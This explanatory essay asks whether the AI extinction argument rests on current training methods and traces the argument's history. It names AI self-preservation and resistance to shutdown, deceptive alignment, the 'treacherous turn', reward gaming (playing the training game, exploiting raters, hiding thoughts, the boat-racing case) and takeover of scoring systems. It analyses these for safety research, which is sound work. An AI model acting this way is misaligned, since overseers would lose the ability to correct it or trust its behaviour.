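# Does the AI extinction argument depend on today's methods, and what counts as the "current paradigm"?

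## What the extinction argument claims, and four meanings of "current paradigm"

The extinction argument holds that building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning an AI much more capable than any human at almost every mental task, would by default lead to the death of all humans. Its best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, who made the case to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). Nobody has built an ASI yet. The best-known AI systems of 2026 are language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train these programs to predict text, then usually train them further to be useful. Critics and defenders disagree over whether the argument is about systems of that kind or about any sufficiently capable AI, however people build it.

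A small quarrel from the autumn of 2025 illustrates most of the dispute. The journalist Ezra Klein asked Yudkowsky about critics who think AI progress is stalling well short of superintelligence, and Yudkowsky answered that he had had to tell "these Johnny-come-lately kids to get off my lawn". One of those critics, the computer scientist Cal Newport, took this to mean that latecomers had no right to an opinion, as he wrote in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who also doubts that language models lead to superintelligence, replied in the comments that Newport had misunderstood. Byrnes explained that the latecomers are people who have never heard of any AI except language models and so think superintelligence must be impossible if language models fall short, whereas Yudkowsky has been around long enough to expect researchers to look for another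 approach.

Newport still held his view in September 2026, when he wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that making large language models (LLMs) bigger "won't be nearly enough". He also pointed out that AI is not the same thing as language models, since the systems that win at board games or drive cars have very little to do with them. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, on their book's companion website, they write that they meant to warn people about superintelligence, not language models in particular, and that they discuss language models because those are the approach currently working. From the shared view that AI is wider than language models, Newport infers that governments could rein in the language-model companies without stalling AI in general, while Yudkowsky and Soares infer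 that a failure of language models would be no great comfort.

### Four premises

Whether their reply works depends on what the argument rests on. It has four premises:

1. Somebody builds an ASI.
2. Its goals come out different from the ones its makers intended. (The usual word for this is misalignment.)
3. It is able to defeat humanity if the two come into conflict.
4. Nobody corrects the error in time.

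None of these refers to a method, but some of the support people give for them is about how engineers build AI today.

The book gives very general grounds for the claim that somebody will build an ASI. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, lists them: company executives are openly planning it and stand to profit, companies could automate AI research itself, and nothing in physics keeps silicon minds below biological ones. MIRI's *The Problem* adds that progress does not stop at the human level. One of its examples is AlphaGo Zero, a program that is not a language model and that went in three days from knowing nothing about the board game Go to outplaying every human, without seeing any human games. These grounds support the claim that ASI will be built at some point much better than the claim that it will be built soon. Estimating a date requires looking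 at particular methods and how fast they are improving.

Methods matter to the premise about goals, which MIRI has defended in two ways. Its older page *Why AI Safety?* says that the case "doesn't assume much" about how people will implement future AI, and argues that whatever objective they give an advanced system probably won't quite match what they want. Researchers now call the problem of picking the right goal outer alignment. *The Problem* puts more weight on inner alignment, the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI calls this the more fundamental problem, for reasons that concern present practice. Engineers set up a procedure that produces a network, they cannot read the network's goals from its internals, and training scores only the behavior they can observe. MIRI expects that there are ways, in principle, to build AI without these defects, but sees no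 realistic hope of doing so in the near term. A method that let engineers write a goal directly into a system would therefore solve the inner problem but not the outer one.

MIRI's main analogy for inner misalignment is natural selection, which in effect had one target, reproductive fitness, and produced humans who like sweet and fatty food and invented junk food. Nobody trains language models by natural selection, so if the analogy is any good, it should apply to every process that shapes a mind by repeatedly keeping what performs well, not just to today's methods. Kraus thinks the analogy is weaker than it looks because evolution had no engineer who could pause it, check its progress and add clever test cases, but that objection isn't confined to today's methods either.

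A difference in goals matters because, as *The Problem* (2025) argues, most of the outcomes an ASI might aim for would be incompatible with human life. People need particular conditions to survive, and the ASI would have other uses for the resources. MIRI also has to show that an ASI would pursue goals at all. It argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-directed behaviour, and gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which keeps replanning around every obstacle to winning. Neither step assumes a particular method of building the ASI.

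The same goes for most of the case that an ASI would win a conflict. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, according to MIRI. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports the authors' further point that an AI can copy itself almost at once, where a human adult takes about twenty years to produce. Any mind that runs as software on chips has these advantages. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power: companies could guard their systems better, biology laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI monitors could read everything a stronger AI writes. (That last safeguard does depend on method a little. It works best on a system that does its thinking in words people can read.)

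The argument that a dangerous AI would be hard to correct depends only partly on today's methods. MIRI argues that an AI with a goal would treat attempts to change the goal, or to switch the AI off, as obstacles to achieving it, and this would hold for any capable goal-directed system. But MIRI also relies on the opacity of modern networks, which makes early warning signs hard to find, and on the claim that many problems will not show up in systems weak enough to be safe. Kraus asks why there should be such a sharp divide between the AIs that people can safely study and the first ones that are too strong to stop. This seems the right question, and the answer could well vary with the method. Researchers who gradually enlarge one design have a series of slightly weaker versions to practise on, which they might not have with a brand-new design.

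### How engineers make today's systems

"Today's methods" covers a handful of techniques, and one small example can carry all of them.

A neural network is a large piece of arithmetic. It turns its input into numbers, combines them with stored numbers called weights or parameters, and produces an output. Suppose a network's whole job is to finish the phrase "the kettle is", that it knows only two words, "boiling" and "singing", and that it has a single weight $w$. Let the probability it gives to "boiling" be

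$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}$$

With $w = 0$, the network gives each word a probability of 50%. It is then trained on a real sentence in which the kettle is boiling. A standard measure of its error is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave the correct word, so the error here is 0.69. Gradient descent repeatedly works out which way to move each weight to lower the error, then moves it a little in that direction. Here the slope of the error is $-(1-p) = -0.5$, so with a step size of 1 the weight rises to 0.5 and the probability of "boiling" rises to 62%. A second sentence of the same kind raises it to 71%, without anyone having programmed in any facts about water.

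Text pretraining applies the same process to hundreds of billions of weights, which start out random, and trillions of words. A network predicts the next word of a physics textbook or a divorce petition better if its weights encode something about physics or divorce, but no engineer decides what the weights encode or where.

Reinforcement learning starts from attempts instead of examples. Suppose the pretrained network is asked how many quarter-litre cups a 1.7-litre kettle can fill to the top. The network writes out perhaps a hundred attempts. A program checks each one for the answer 6, and the training procedure makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely next time, without anyone supplying the working. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes how companies do this with mathematics and code, where a program can check the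 answer, and credits it with much of the recent progress in reasoning. A model that has learned in this way to work at length before it answers is called a reasoning model. In the earlier form of reinforcement learning, people rewarded the answers they liked.

Scaling means making a system more capable with more computing power, more data and more parameters, while leaving the method largely as it was.

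In the kettle network, anyone can see that a higher $w$ means more boiling. Nobody can read 500 billion weights this way. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Why does gradient descent matter?*, use this difference to explain why experts sometimes insist that they understand AI perfectly well. The experts understand the program that adjusts the weights, which is ordinary readable code, but very little is known about what the adjusted weights are doing.

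### Narrow and wide readings

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the word "paradigm" its scientific sense. Cristianini's *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence* applies Kuhn's idea to AI with some care. In this account, a paradigm shift happens when a research community replaces one set of assumptions and values with another, and AI's latest shift was to learning from data. People arguing about extinction are usually less careful, and they use "current paradigm" in at least four ways.

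The narrowest meaning, the scaling reading, is today's training recipe made larger. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, was using this meaning when he said, as quoted in Transformer, that nobody would reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs". Because he said "just", his statement would still be true if somebody reached human level by adding a new stage of training to a language model.

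The language-model reading covers any system built around a language model, whatever training stages and tools its makers add. Byrnes uses this broad reading in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), where he says that language models will never reach ASI, even with images and sound in their training data, added reinforcement learning and helper software. Because his claim rules out more systems than LeCun's does, there are many more ways it could turn out to be wrong.

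The deep-learning reading is wider still and covers any large neural network trained by gradient descent. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) treats the history of AI as a family tree, with neural networks near the root, modern deep learning further up, and language models and then reasoning models on the branches. Some people say that human-level AI needs a new paradigm, and the essay asks them how far back the new branch would have to start. For LeCun, it could start within deep learning. For the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another sceptic about language models, it would have to combine deep learning with something else.

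Under the widest reading, grown-not-designed, the current paradigm is any method that produces a capable system whose makers cannot say how it works inside. MIRI's arguments about inner alignment fit this reading best. This reading excludes a program that researchers built in the 1970s by interviewing doctors about how they recognise bacterial infections and turning the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. That program was much less capable than a modern network, and a person could read why it gave its answers.

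Three systems help to tell the readings apart: a larger version of today's chatbots, a reasoning model, and a network that never trained on human text, such as AlphaZero, which learned several board games with no human games to copy. David Silver, who led that line of work at Google DeepMind, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for a company that hopes to reach superintelligence in a similar way, through experience and play.

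| Reading of "current paradigm" | Larger chatbot | Reasoning model | Network with no human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Inside | Outside before about 2024, inside since | Outside |
| Language-model | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Deep-learning | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Grown-not-designed | Inside | Inside | Inside |

The reasoning-model cell is hard to fill in under the scaling reading, because "today's recipe" refers to different things as methods change. A 2023 forecast that scaling would fail is hard to score against a system that was partly scaled and partly new. Even the language-model row is open to argument. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten wrote that "current AIs are no longer LLMs", presumably because so much of their training is now something other than predicting text.

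The table does not separate the bottom two rows. Separating them requires a system that is opaque but didn't come from gradient descent, such as a program bred by evolutionary search over many generations. The readings also don't nest perfectly. A few companies are attaching hand-built logical machinery to language models, and such a hybrid fits the language-model reading but only partly fits the deep-learning one. The book limits its thesis to "anything remotely like current techniques", but that phrase alone does not settle which of the four readings its authors mean.

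### Arrival and danger

People often confuse the question of whether the arrival of ASI depends on today's methods with the question of whether its danger does. Newport's autumn essay is only about arrival. He compares Yudkowsky to someone who lectures a bioethics conference on fences for cloned tyrannosaurs, when nobody has shown that cloning one is possible. The comparison implies nothing about whether a tyrannosaur would be safe.

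*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) keeps the two apart by drawing a decision tree. The arrival of transformative AI is the first fork, and whether AI takes over, and with what goals, comes at later ones. It is easy to extend this to methods. If $m$ stands for the method that produces the first ASI, then

$$P(\text{extinction by ASI}) = \sum_m P(m)\,P(\text{extinction} \mid m)$$

where the $P(m)$ add up to less than 1 if there is some chance that no ASI arrives in the period under discussion. The first factor is about arrival and the other about danger.

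As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a language model is the first superintelligence, a 30% chance that some other method produces it first, and a 20% chance that nothing does. Suppose also that extinction follows in 40% of the language-model cases and 60% of the other-method cases. The total chance of extinction is then 38%. If a critic proves that language models can never become superintelligent, the total falls to 18% if their 50% all moves to "nothing does", but rises to 48% if it all moves to other methods. So we can't tell from the critic's proof alone whether to worry less. Astral Codex Ten makes a related complaint about the popular objection that language models are a dead end and therefore superintelligence is too far off to matter, arguing that the conclusion does not follow even if the premise is true.

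Newport and Byrnes both doubt that language models will lead to ASI, but they disagree about whether something else will. Newport expects that nothing will, at least within any period worth planning for, because he thinks ASI is many key innovations away if it is possible at all. Byrnes sees a substantial chance that an undiscovered method modelled on the brain will, and he expects that method to be more dangerous than language models.

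Doubting today's methods and still worrying seems to be common among researchers, or at least it was. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, many of whom had published machine-learning papers, and got 111 answers. Only 27% agreed that "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI", where AGI meant AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least half the sample had the concern without endorsing the claim about existing methods. This is weak evidence about extinction, since "catastrophic" covers much more than extinction, only a tenth of those invited took part, and AI has advanced a lot since. Field's wording also left respondents to decide how wide a "paradigm"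 is.

Someone can answer yes to either of the two questions and no to the other. A reader who replied to Byrnes under Newport's essay granted that human extinction is a likely result if anyone builds a true superintelligence. But the same reader thought that predictions of ASI by some route other than language models rest mostly on "vibes", that how close current systems are is what matters, and that a ban on stronger language models was therefore unnecessary. On this view, ASI is dangerous however it is built, and only the prospect of its coming soon depends on today's methods.

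Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist and former DeepMind researcher interviewed by Transformer, holds nearly the opposite view. He allows that there may be several paths to intelligence but thinks some are more dangerous than others. He thinks a network trained on an enormous amount of human writing starts out near ordinary human values, while a system that learns only from its own experience does not. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents trained by reinforcement learning to play a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race.

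MIRI also thinks that the danger of ASI depends on today's methods but its arrival does not, though this is true of the danger only if "today's methods" has its widest meaning. Yudkowsky and Soares think that ASI could come from language models or from something else, and they do not think that swapping one opaque network for another would make it safe. MIRI's assessment of the danger would change if a new method let engineers understand what they had built and choose its goals. Such a method would depart from the current paradigm on the grown-not-designed reading. A network like AlphaZero, which departs from it on both of the narrower readings, would not be enough to change the assessment.

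## 1965 to 2022: from arguments about any intelligent agent to arguments about trained networks

The oldest versions of the extinction argument don't specify a method of building AI, and at least one author explicitly said the method was irrelevant. People began seriously tying the argument to neural networks only around 2016, when it started to look as if they might be enough to build the kind of AI the argument describes.

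### Machines that design machines

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the oldest part of the argument. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

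Good did have a design in mind. He thought the builders would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, and he used a theory of how groups of brain cells store meaning. But someone who thinks that theory is wrong can still accept the inference, because it depends only on what the machine can do.

The inference requires that the gains not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next. Suppose a machine of ability 100 designs one of ability 110, and each later generation gains half as much as the one before. Ability then never passes 120, so there is no intelligence explosion. Whether the gains hold up could depend a good deal on the kind of machine, which Good's definition doesn't specify.

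Good opened by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he did not argue that the machine would kill anyone. In full, his best-known line says that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. It took another four decades for someone to give a general reason why the machine might not be docile.

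### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave that reason with the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would have certain tendencies unless their builders explicitly counteracted them. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defined an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal, and said he didn't care whether people built it from neural nets, theorem provers, genetic algorithms or anything else.

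The reasoning is easiest to follow as a calculation. Let $U(o)$ be a number for how well an outcome $o$ serves the system's goal. The system picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it wins, and it expects to win 9,000 more if it stays on and none if someone switches it off. Lowering the chance of a switch-off by one percentage point then adds 90 expected wins. The robot takes an action that does this unless the action loses it more than 90 wins in some other way. The calculation doesn't include fear of death or the owner's wishes. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining this to friends, although members of his audiences had stood up red in the face and screamed at him about it.

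The same calculation yields the other drives. More processors would improve the robot's chess, so it has a reason to acquire them, and its goal gives it no reason to care who owns them. A better algorithm would help in every later game, so it has a reason to improve itself. If engineers put a barrier around its code, it has a reason to get past the barrier, perhaps by building a second program to do what the first one can't. It also has a reason to guard its goal. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. Judged by the agent's original goal, that change would be about the worst thing that could happen to it.

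All this assumes a system with one consistent goal, but real systems might have inconsistent goals. Omohundro's answer was that inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving between the three cities, paying for petrol without ending up anywhere better. A theorem from economics shows that any agent that can't be exploited in ways like this behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. Markets and evolution remove only the inconsistencies that some competitor is already exploiting, but Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for all of its own and remove them when doing so took few enough resources.

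This is the weakest step in Omohundro's argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom agreed with most of the rest, but in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) he found no strong general reason for an agent to make itself fully coherent. An agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by being somewhat inconsistent, and removing the inconsistencies takes effort. Omohundro's argument is therefore strong for a coherent agent that cares about the long run, but weaker on whether a capable system will become one, which could depend on how it is built.

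### Any mind, any goal

Yudkowsky was working on the same questions at about the same time. Yudkowsky (2006), a draft of the chapter published in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, began with the warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. He was most worried that people would assume an artificial mind would resemble a human one. His example was old science-fiction magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and didn't consider whether an insect would. Yudkowsky argued that the range of possible minds is enormous, that human minds make up a tiny part of it, and that an AI from elsewhere in that range could harm people without hating them, because it had another use for their atoms.

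Most of the chapter doesn't depend on any particular technology, but one passage is about training. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed that machines should learn to recognise human happiness from smiling faces and other signs, and be rewarded when people are happy. Yudkowsky objected that a system trained on pictures of smiles might count a microscopic smiley face as a smile, and that a superintelligence with that goal might fill the galaxy with them. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. To Hibbard, reinforcement learning is just a framework that separates a system's motives from its means of achieving them. The two men disagreed about whether a failure belonged to one technique or to a whole family of them, which is also the issue in the present dispute.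 Hibbard was right about the definition, but Yudkowsky's objection doesn't depend on equating reinforcement learning with neural networks. It applies to any system that learns what to value from examples and then meets something the examples didn't cover.

Bostrom gave the general argument its standard form. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and deliberately leaves out moral insight. Someone who believes that a fully rational being would see the moral truth and act on it can still accept the thesis, because an agent might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty moral insight requires. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as an agent with an urgent desire to be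 stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is a more careful version of Omohundro's drives. It holds that some intermediate aims help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, better technology, and resources. He disliked the word "drive" because people can find something useful, such as filing a tax return, without having a drive to do it. Even a modest goal can lead an agent to seek more resources. An agent that has to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there are 32, as long as checking didn't sacrifice anything it cared about. Bostrom added that the reasoning gets more complicated when an agent has powerful rivals or lacks the technology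 to use extra resources.

Neither thesis is a prediction about what people will build. Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible, and it could be true even if every AI ever built were kind. To argue that AI is dangerous, Bostrom added that an AI that values only the digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare. That is surely true if a programmer must write the goal in code, since a program for pi takes a few lines and nobody knows how to write one for welfare. The claim isn't obvious for a network that learns from human writing.

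Bostrom also described two ways of predicting a superintelligence's goals that do depend on how people build it. If the designers are competent, it will have the goals they chose. If they make it by copying a human brain into software, it may inherit that person's motives, though the copying could corrupt them. So even in the most general form of the argument, the outcome could depend on the method. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined the two theses with the possibility of the first superintelligence gaining a decisive lead over everyone else. It also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to win.

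### Services instead of agents

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thought that these arguments all rested on a picture of AI as a single mind with a plan, which researchers had borrowed from an idealised model of human decision makers. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) suggested looking at how companies develop AI and what they use it for. They mostly produce services, each of which does a limited task with limited resources and then stops.

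Drexler gave the example of a superhuman translator, which might need to know a great deal of psychology, history and geophysics but would still only turn one text into another. It would lose nothing by being switched off after the last page, so its equivalent of the 90 wins in the chess robot's calculation is zero. Drexler used Bostrom's first thesis to argue that the second does not hold in general. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, then a very high level can go with a small, short-term goal, which gives no reason to seize resources or resist being switched off.

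A large enough collection of services, including the service of making new ones, could do any task. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. AI would still improve AI, possibly very fast, but through a research process made of many parts rather than one system rewriting itself. He said that this model needed no assumptions about the content of future AI technologies, so both sides were claiming that their arguments did not depend on method. They disagreed about what sort of product the methods would be used to make.

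In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo (2019), an AI safety researcher, thought Drexler was probably right that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AI, but he still expected unified agents to eventually outcompete services. He argued that services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, while less powerful services are harder to combine into something that can compete with an agent. He gave his own post as an example of a task that wouldn't divide easily, because he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's view in mind while writing it. He also imagined a company whose chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or the way another AI carries it out. The company no longer needs the executive, and what remains is a system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with the goal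 of maximising shareholder value.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, wrote a summary of Drexler's report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. In the comments, Wei Dai raised the harder case of a service that only makes plans. If someone asks it how to cure cancer, why would being a bounded service stop it from proposing a plan that involves killing everyone? Shah replied that the dangerous aims would then be in the plan, not in the service, which felt to him easier to deal with, though he couldn't really say why. *Tools want to become agents* makes the related point that the best plan for almost anything would use the cleverest resource available, which may be the planning AI itself, acting as an agent.

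Another reply is that developers have commercial reasons to build agents. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems that only advise people will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than systems that act. Yudkowsky and Soares later wrote in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because their users want it. Drexler himself partly agreed. In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, he described his model as adding to the worries about agents, not replacing them, and said that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably".

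So the reply shows that somebody will build agents, but it doesn't show that those agents will have goals that extend indefinitely into the future, which Omohundro's calculation requires. An agent that spends an afternoon booking flights might have no such goals.

By 2019 it was hard to defend or attack the argument about agents in general without discussing neural networks. Ngo and Shah's best argument came from end-to-end training, in which engineers train one network on a whole task instead of joining up parts that people designed. This had been beating the more structured approach in one field after another, which suggested to them that a single large agent would beat a set of separate services. Shah's best argument on Drexler's side was that every current technique produced systems that optimise over a limited stretch of time, and he wrote that it was quite unclear how to get anything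 else from those techniques.

### What if no new idea is needed?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had recommended looking at neural networks directly. In *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016), he asked what would follow if people built artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as a person in all areas, without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic AGI". He thought it plausible that a large neural network could reproduce quick, intuitive human thought, that simple additions such as memory could supply the rest, and that some form of reinforcement learning could train the combination.

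Christiano argued that prosaic AGI was a good possibility to work on, though he did not claim that AGI would definitely arrive this way. Nobody knew how to align a prosaic AGI, and building one wouldn't necessarily teach anybody how. But its ingredients already existed, so researchers could start studying the problem at once, whereas they might have to wait if AGI needed some unknown insight. He narrowed the question to today's methods because people could make progress on them, and someone could agree with him while thinking that other methods were just as dangerous.

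### How training could produce a goal of its own

Bostrom had described in *Superintelligence* how an AI might carry out its programmers' written goal in a way they never intended. A trained network could also end up with a goal that nobody wrote down, and Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues proposed a mechanism for that in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019).

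Training uses gradient descent to search for settings of a network's weights that score well. On a varied enough set of tasks, a network that stores a separate response for every situation may do worse than one that itself searches, by considering possible actions and choosing the one that best meets some internal standard. If so, training may produce the second kind of network, which Hubinger and colleagues called a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). They called its internal standard the mesa-objective. Engineers choose the standard used in training, but nobody chooses the mesa-objective, and training affects it only through the behaviour it produces.

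One of their examples is a cleaning robot. Engineers train it to leave as little dust as possible in a room, but it learns the goal of collecting as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. During training, the two goals lead to the same behaviour. They diverge when someone puts the robot in a room with a potted plant, where it can collect more dust by vacuuming up the soil. This is worse than an ordinary malfunction because the robot is still competent.

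"Risks from Learned Optimization" treats deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training because it is being trained, as the most worrying case. For this to happen, the system must care about what happens after the next adjustment to its weights, be able to model the fact that training is selecting it by some standard, and expect the threat of adjustment to end at some point. Suppose that openly pursuing its own goal would gain the system 1 unit now, after which training would change the goal. Behaving well instead gives it a probability $q$ of gaining 100 units later. Behaving well is the better strategy whenever $100q > 1$, so a 2% chance would be enough. This is Omohundro's point about guarding one's goals, applied to the threat from gradient descent.

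Hubinger and colleagues described a possible route from an ordinary training run to an agent like Bostrom's, but left open how often this would happen. Any process that keeps whatever scores well could follow the route, not just gradient descent, and they used natural selection and human beings as an example. The route doesn't exist for a program whose engineers write its goal in readable code.

### Takeover from one recipe

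Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, was much more specific. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) follows a fictional company, Magma, as it trains a model called Alex to do scientific research on a computer. The recipe runs roughly as follows:

1. Magma trains a large neural network to predict what comes next in a huge collection of text, images and other data.
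2. It trains the network to imitate people doing tasks on a computer.
3. It uses reinforcement learning on a very wide range of tasks, with scores that come partly from automatic checks and partly from people's judgements of the results.
4. It sets many copies of Alex to work on research, including AI research, and goes on training them on how well they do.

Cotra called this "human feedback on diverse tasks" and made three assumptions about the setting. The first is that Magma is in a race and wants to build powerful AI as soon as it can. The second is that the recipe is enough to produce a model that can speed up science enormously. The third is that Magma's safety efforts are naive. The company rewards good behaviour, penalises bad behaviour and tests the model in the obvious ways, but it takes no special measures against a model that behaves well in order to pass the tests.

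Suppose Alex does 1,000 tasks, and an honest report gets the best score on 980 of them. On the other 20, the scorers prefer a pleasing mistake, perhaps because they share a bias or can't follow the mathematics. A model that works out what the scorers will like and supplies it, which Cotra called "playing the training game", gets the top score on all 1,000. Training therefore favours that model over one that is always honest, even though Magma wanted the honest one and the two behave identically on 98% of the tasks. To play the training game well, Alex needs to understand that it is a machine-learning model, how people train it and what they tend to miss. A model good enough to do original science would probably understand all that.

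Penalties don't obviously help. If Magma catches Alex in a lie and gives it a low score, Alex might learn either "don't lie" or "don't lie when they can check", since both lessons fit the data.

While people can still check Alex's work and retrain it, playing the training game means behaving well. Cotra thought this would change in the fourth step, when thousands of copies are doing research faster than anyone can follow. If Alex has come to care about high scores, taking control of the computers that record them is safer than relying on Magma's continued approval. Control also helps if Alex has come to care about something else that happened to go along with high scores. At this point the argument no longer depends on the recipe and is the same as Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence.

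Cotra's conclusion is conditional, as her title makes clear, and she discussed several countermeasures that might work. She presented the recipe as the easiest route to powerful AI, not the only one. If a company could reliably detect dishonest answers, or relied much less on people's judgements, one step in her argument would fail, although the other steps might still lead to the same outcome in another way.

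Ngo returned to the subject in the same year with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers similar training and explains where a wrong goal might come from. People may consistently reward the wrong thing. The network may learn to pursue the feedback itself, such as the number that records its score. Or it may learn to pursue something that happened to accompany reward in the training tasks but that nobody cared about, as dust in the vacuum cleaner did. More reliable scoring would help with the first problem but do little for the other two. They argued that some of these goals could be broad, meaning that they apply over long periods and in unfamiliar situations, and that broad goals are the ones that make power worth having. This partly answers Drexler, because engineers may want a bounded service, but what they get depends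 on which goals training happens to strengthen, and nobody directly selects those goals for being narrow.

### Sorting the "List of Lethalities"

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) contains 43 numbered reasons for expecting disaster. It takes orthogonality and instrumental convergence as known. The reasons are of quite different kinds, and sorting some of the main ones by what they depend on gives the following:

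| Claim in the list | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| AI ability won't stop at the human level | Any superintelligence |
| A superintelligence with modest access to the world could become overwhelmingly powerful | Any superintelligence |
| Failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal, so nobody can learn from it | Any superintelligence |
| A system that plans towards a goal tends to resist correction | Any system that plans |
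| Training on safe examples has to carry over to situations too dangerous to train on | Any system that learns from examples |
| Training hard for a target doesn't put that target inside the system as its goal | Training by loss or reward |
| No reliable signal says whether an output is really aligned, so there is nothing to train on | Training by loss or reward |
| Human raters make systematic errors, and the system can learn to exploit them | Reward from people's judgements |
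| Penalising the bad thoughts that researchers detect also teaches the system to hide them | Training by loss or reward |
| Nobody knows what is going on inside giant arrays of numbers | Opaque networks, however people produce them |

Yudkowsky's claims about the power of a superintelligence and about what is at stake are nearly all independent of method, while his claims about why its goals would come out wrong are nearly all about training. He explicitly limited one item to current methods, writing that "on the current optimization paradigm" there is no general idea of how to get particular inner properties into a system, or of how to verify that they are there. He wrote this three years before the book whose thesis names current techniques.

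He also wrote that he wasn't claiming the problem was impossible in principle. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence within months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that really work. So he was arguing that the available methods are deadly and that people won't get enough attempts to find ones that aren't.

One item in the list says that capabilities generalise further than alignment, and Soares made it the centre of *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He argued that a system with false beliefs about physics will eventually build something that doesn't work, and that failures like this correct its beliefs in every field it enters, but nothing similar corrects its goals when they differ from what its makers wanted. Soares drew on MIRI's usual analogy with natural selection. Brains that evolved for life on the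 savannah were good enough to get humans to the moon, but humans also invented contraception, even though selection had favoured reproduction. He expected something similar to happen to an AI when its abilities suddenly began to apply almost everywhere. He called this the "sharp left turn", and thought that alignment techniques that had worked until then would probably stop working.

The argument depends on the turn being sharp. If abilities grow gradually, developers can keep correcting the system's behaviour as it enters each new field, and they provide feedback about goals even if physics doesn't. The argument also depends on the system having goals that can fail to carry over. Omohundro's self-improving agent has an explicit utility function, which it protects and keeps unchanged as it becomes more capable. Soares was worried about a system with no explicit utility function, only a mix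 of habits that looked like the right goal on the tasks its trainers had tried. Omohundro's reasoning would apply to that system later, once it had sorted out those habits and begun to protect whatever goals resulted.

### What a new method would change

In 2012, the main reasons given for expecting an AI to have a harmful goal were that such goals are possible and that humane ones are hard to write in code. By 2022, these papers had added an account of how a training run could produce a harmful goal, with a cause for each step. A critic can dispute Cotra's account by training a network and looking at how it behaves, whereas disputing Omohundro's required arguing about what rational agents do.

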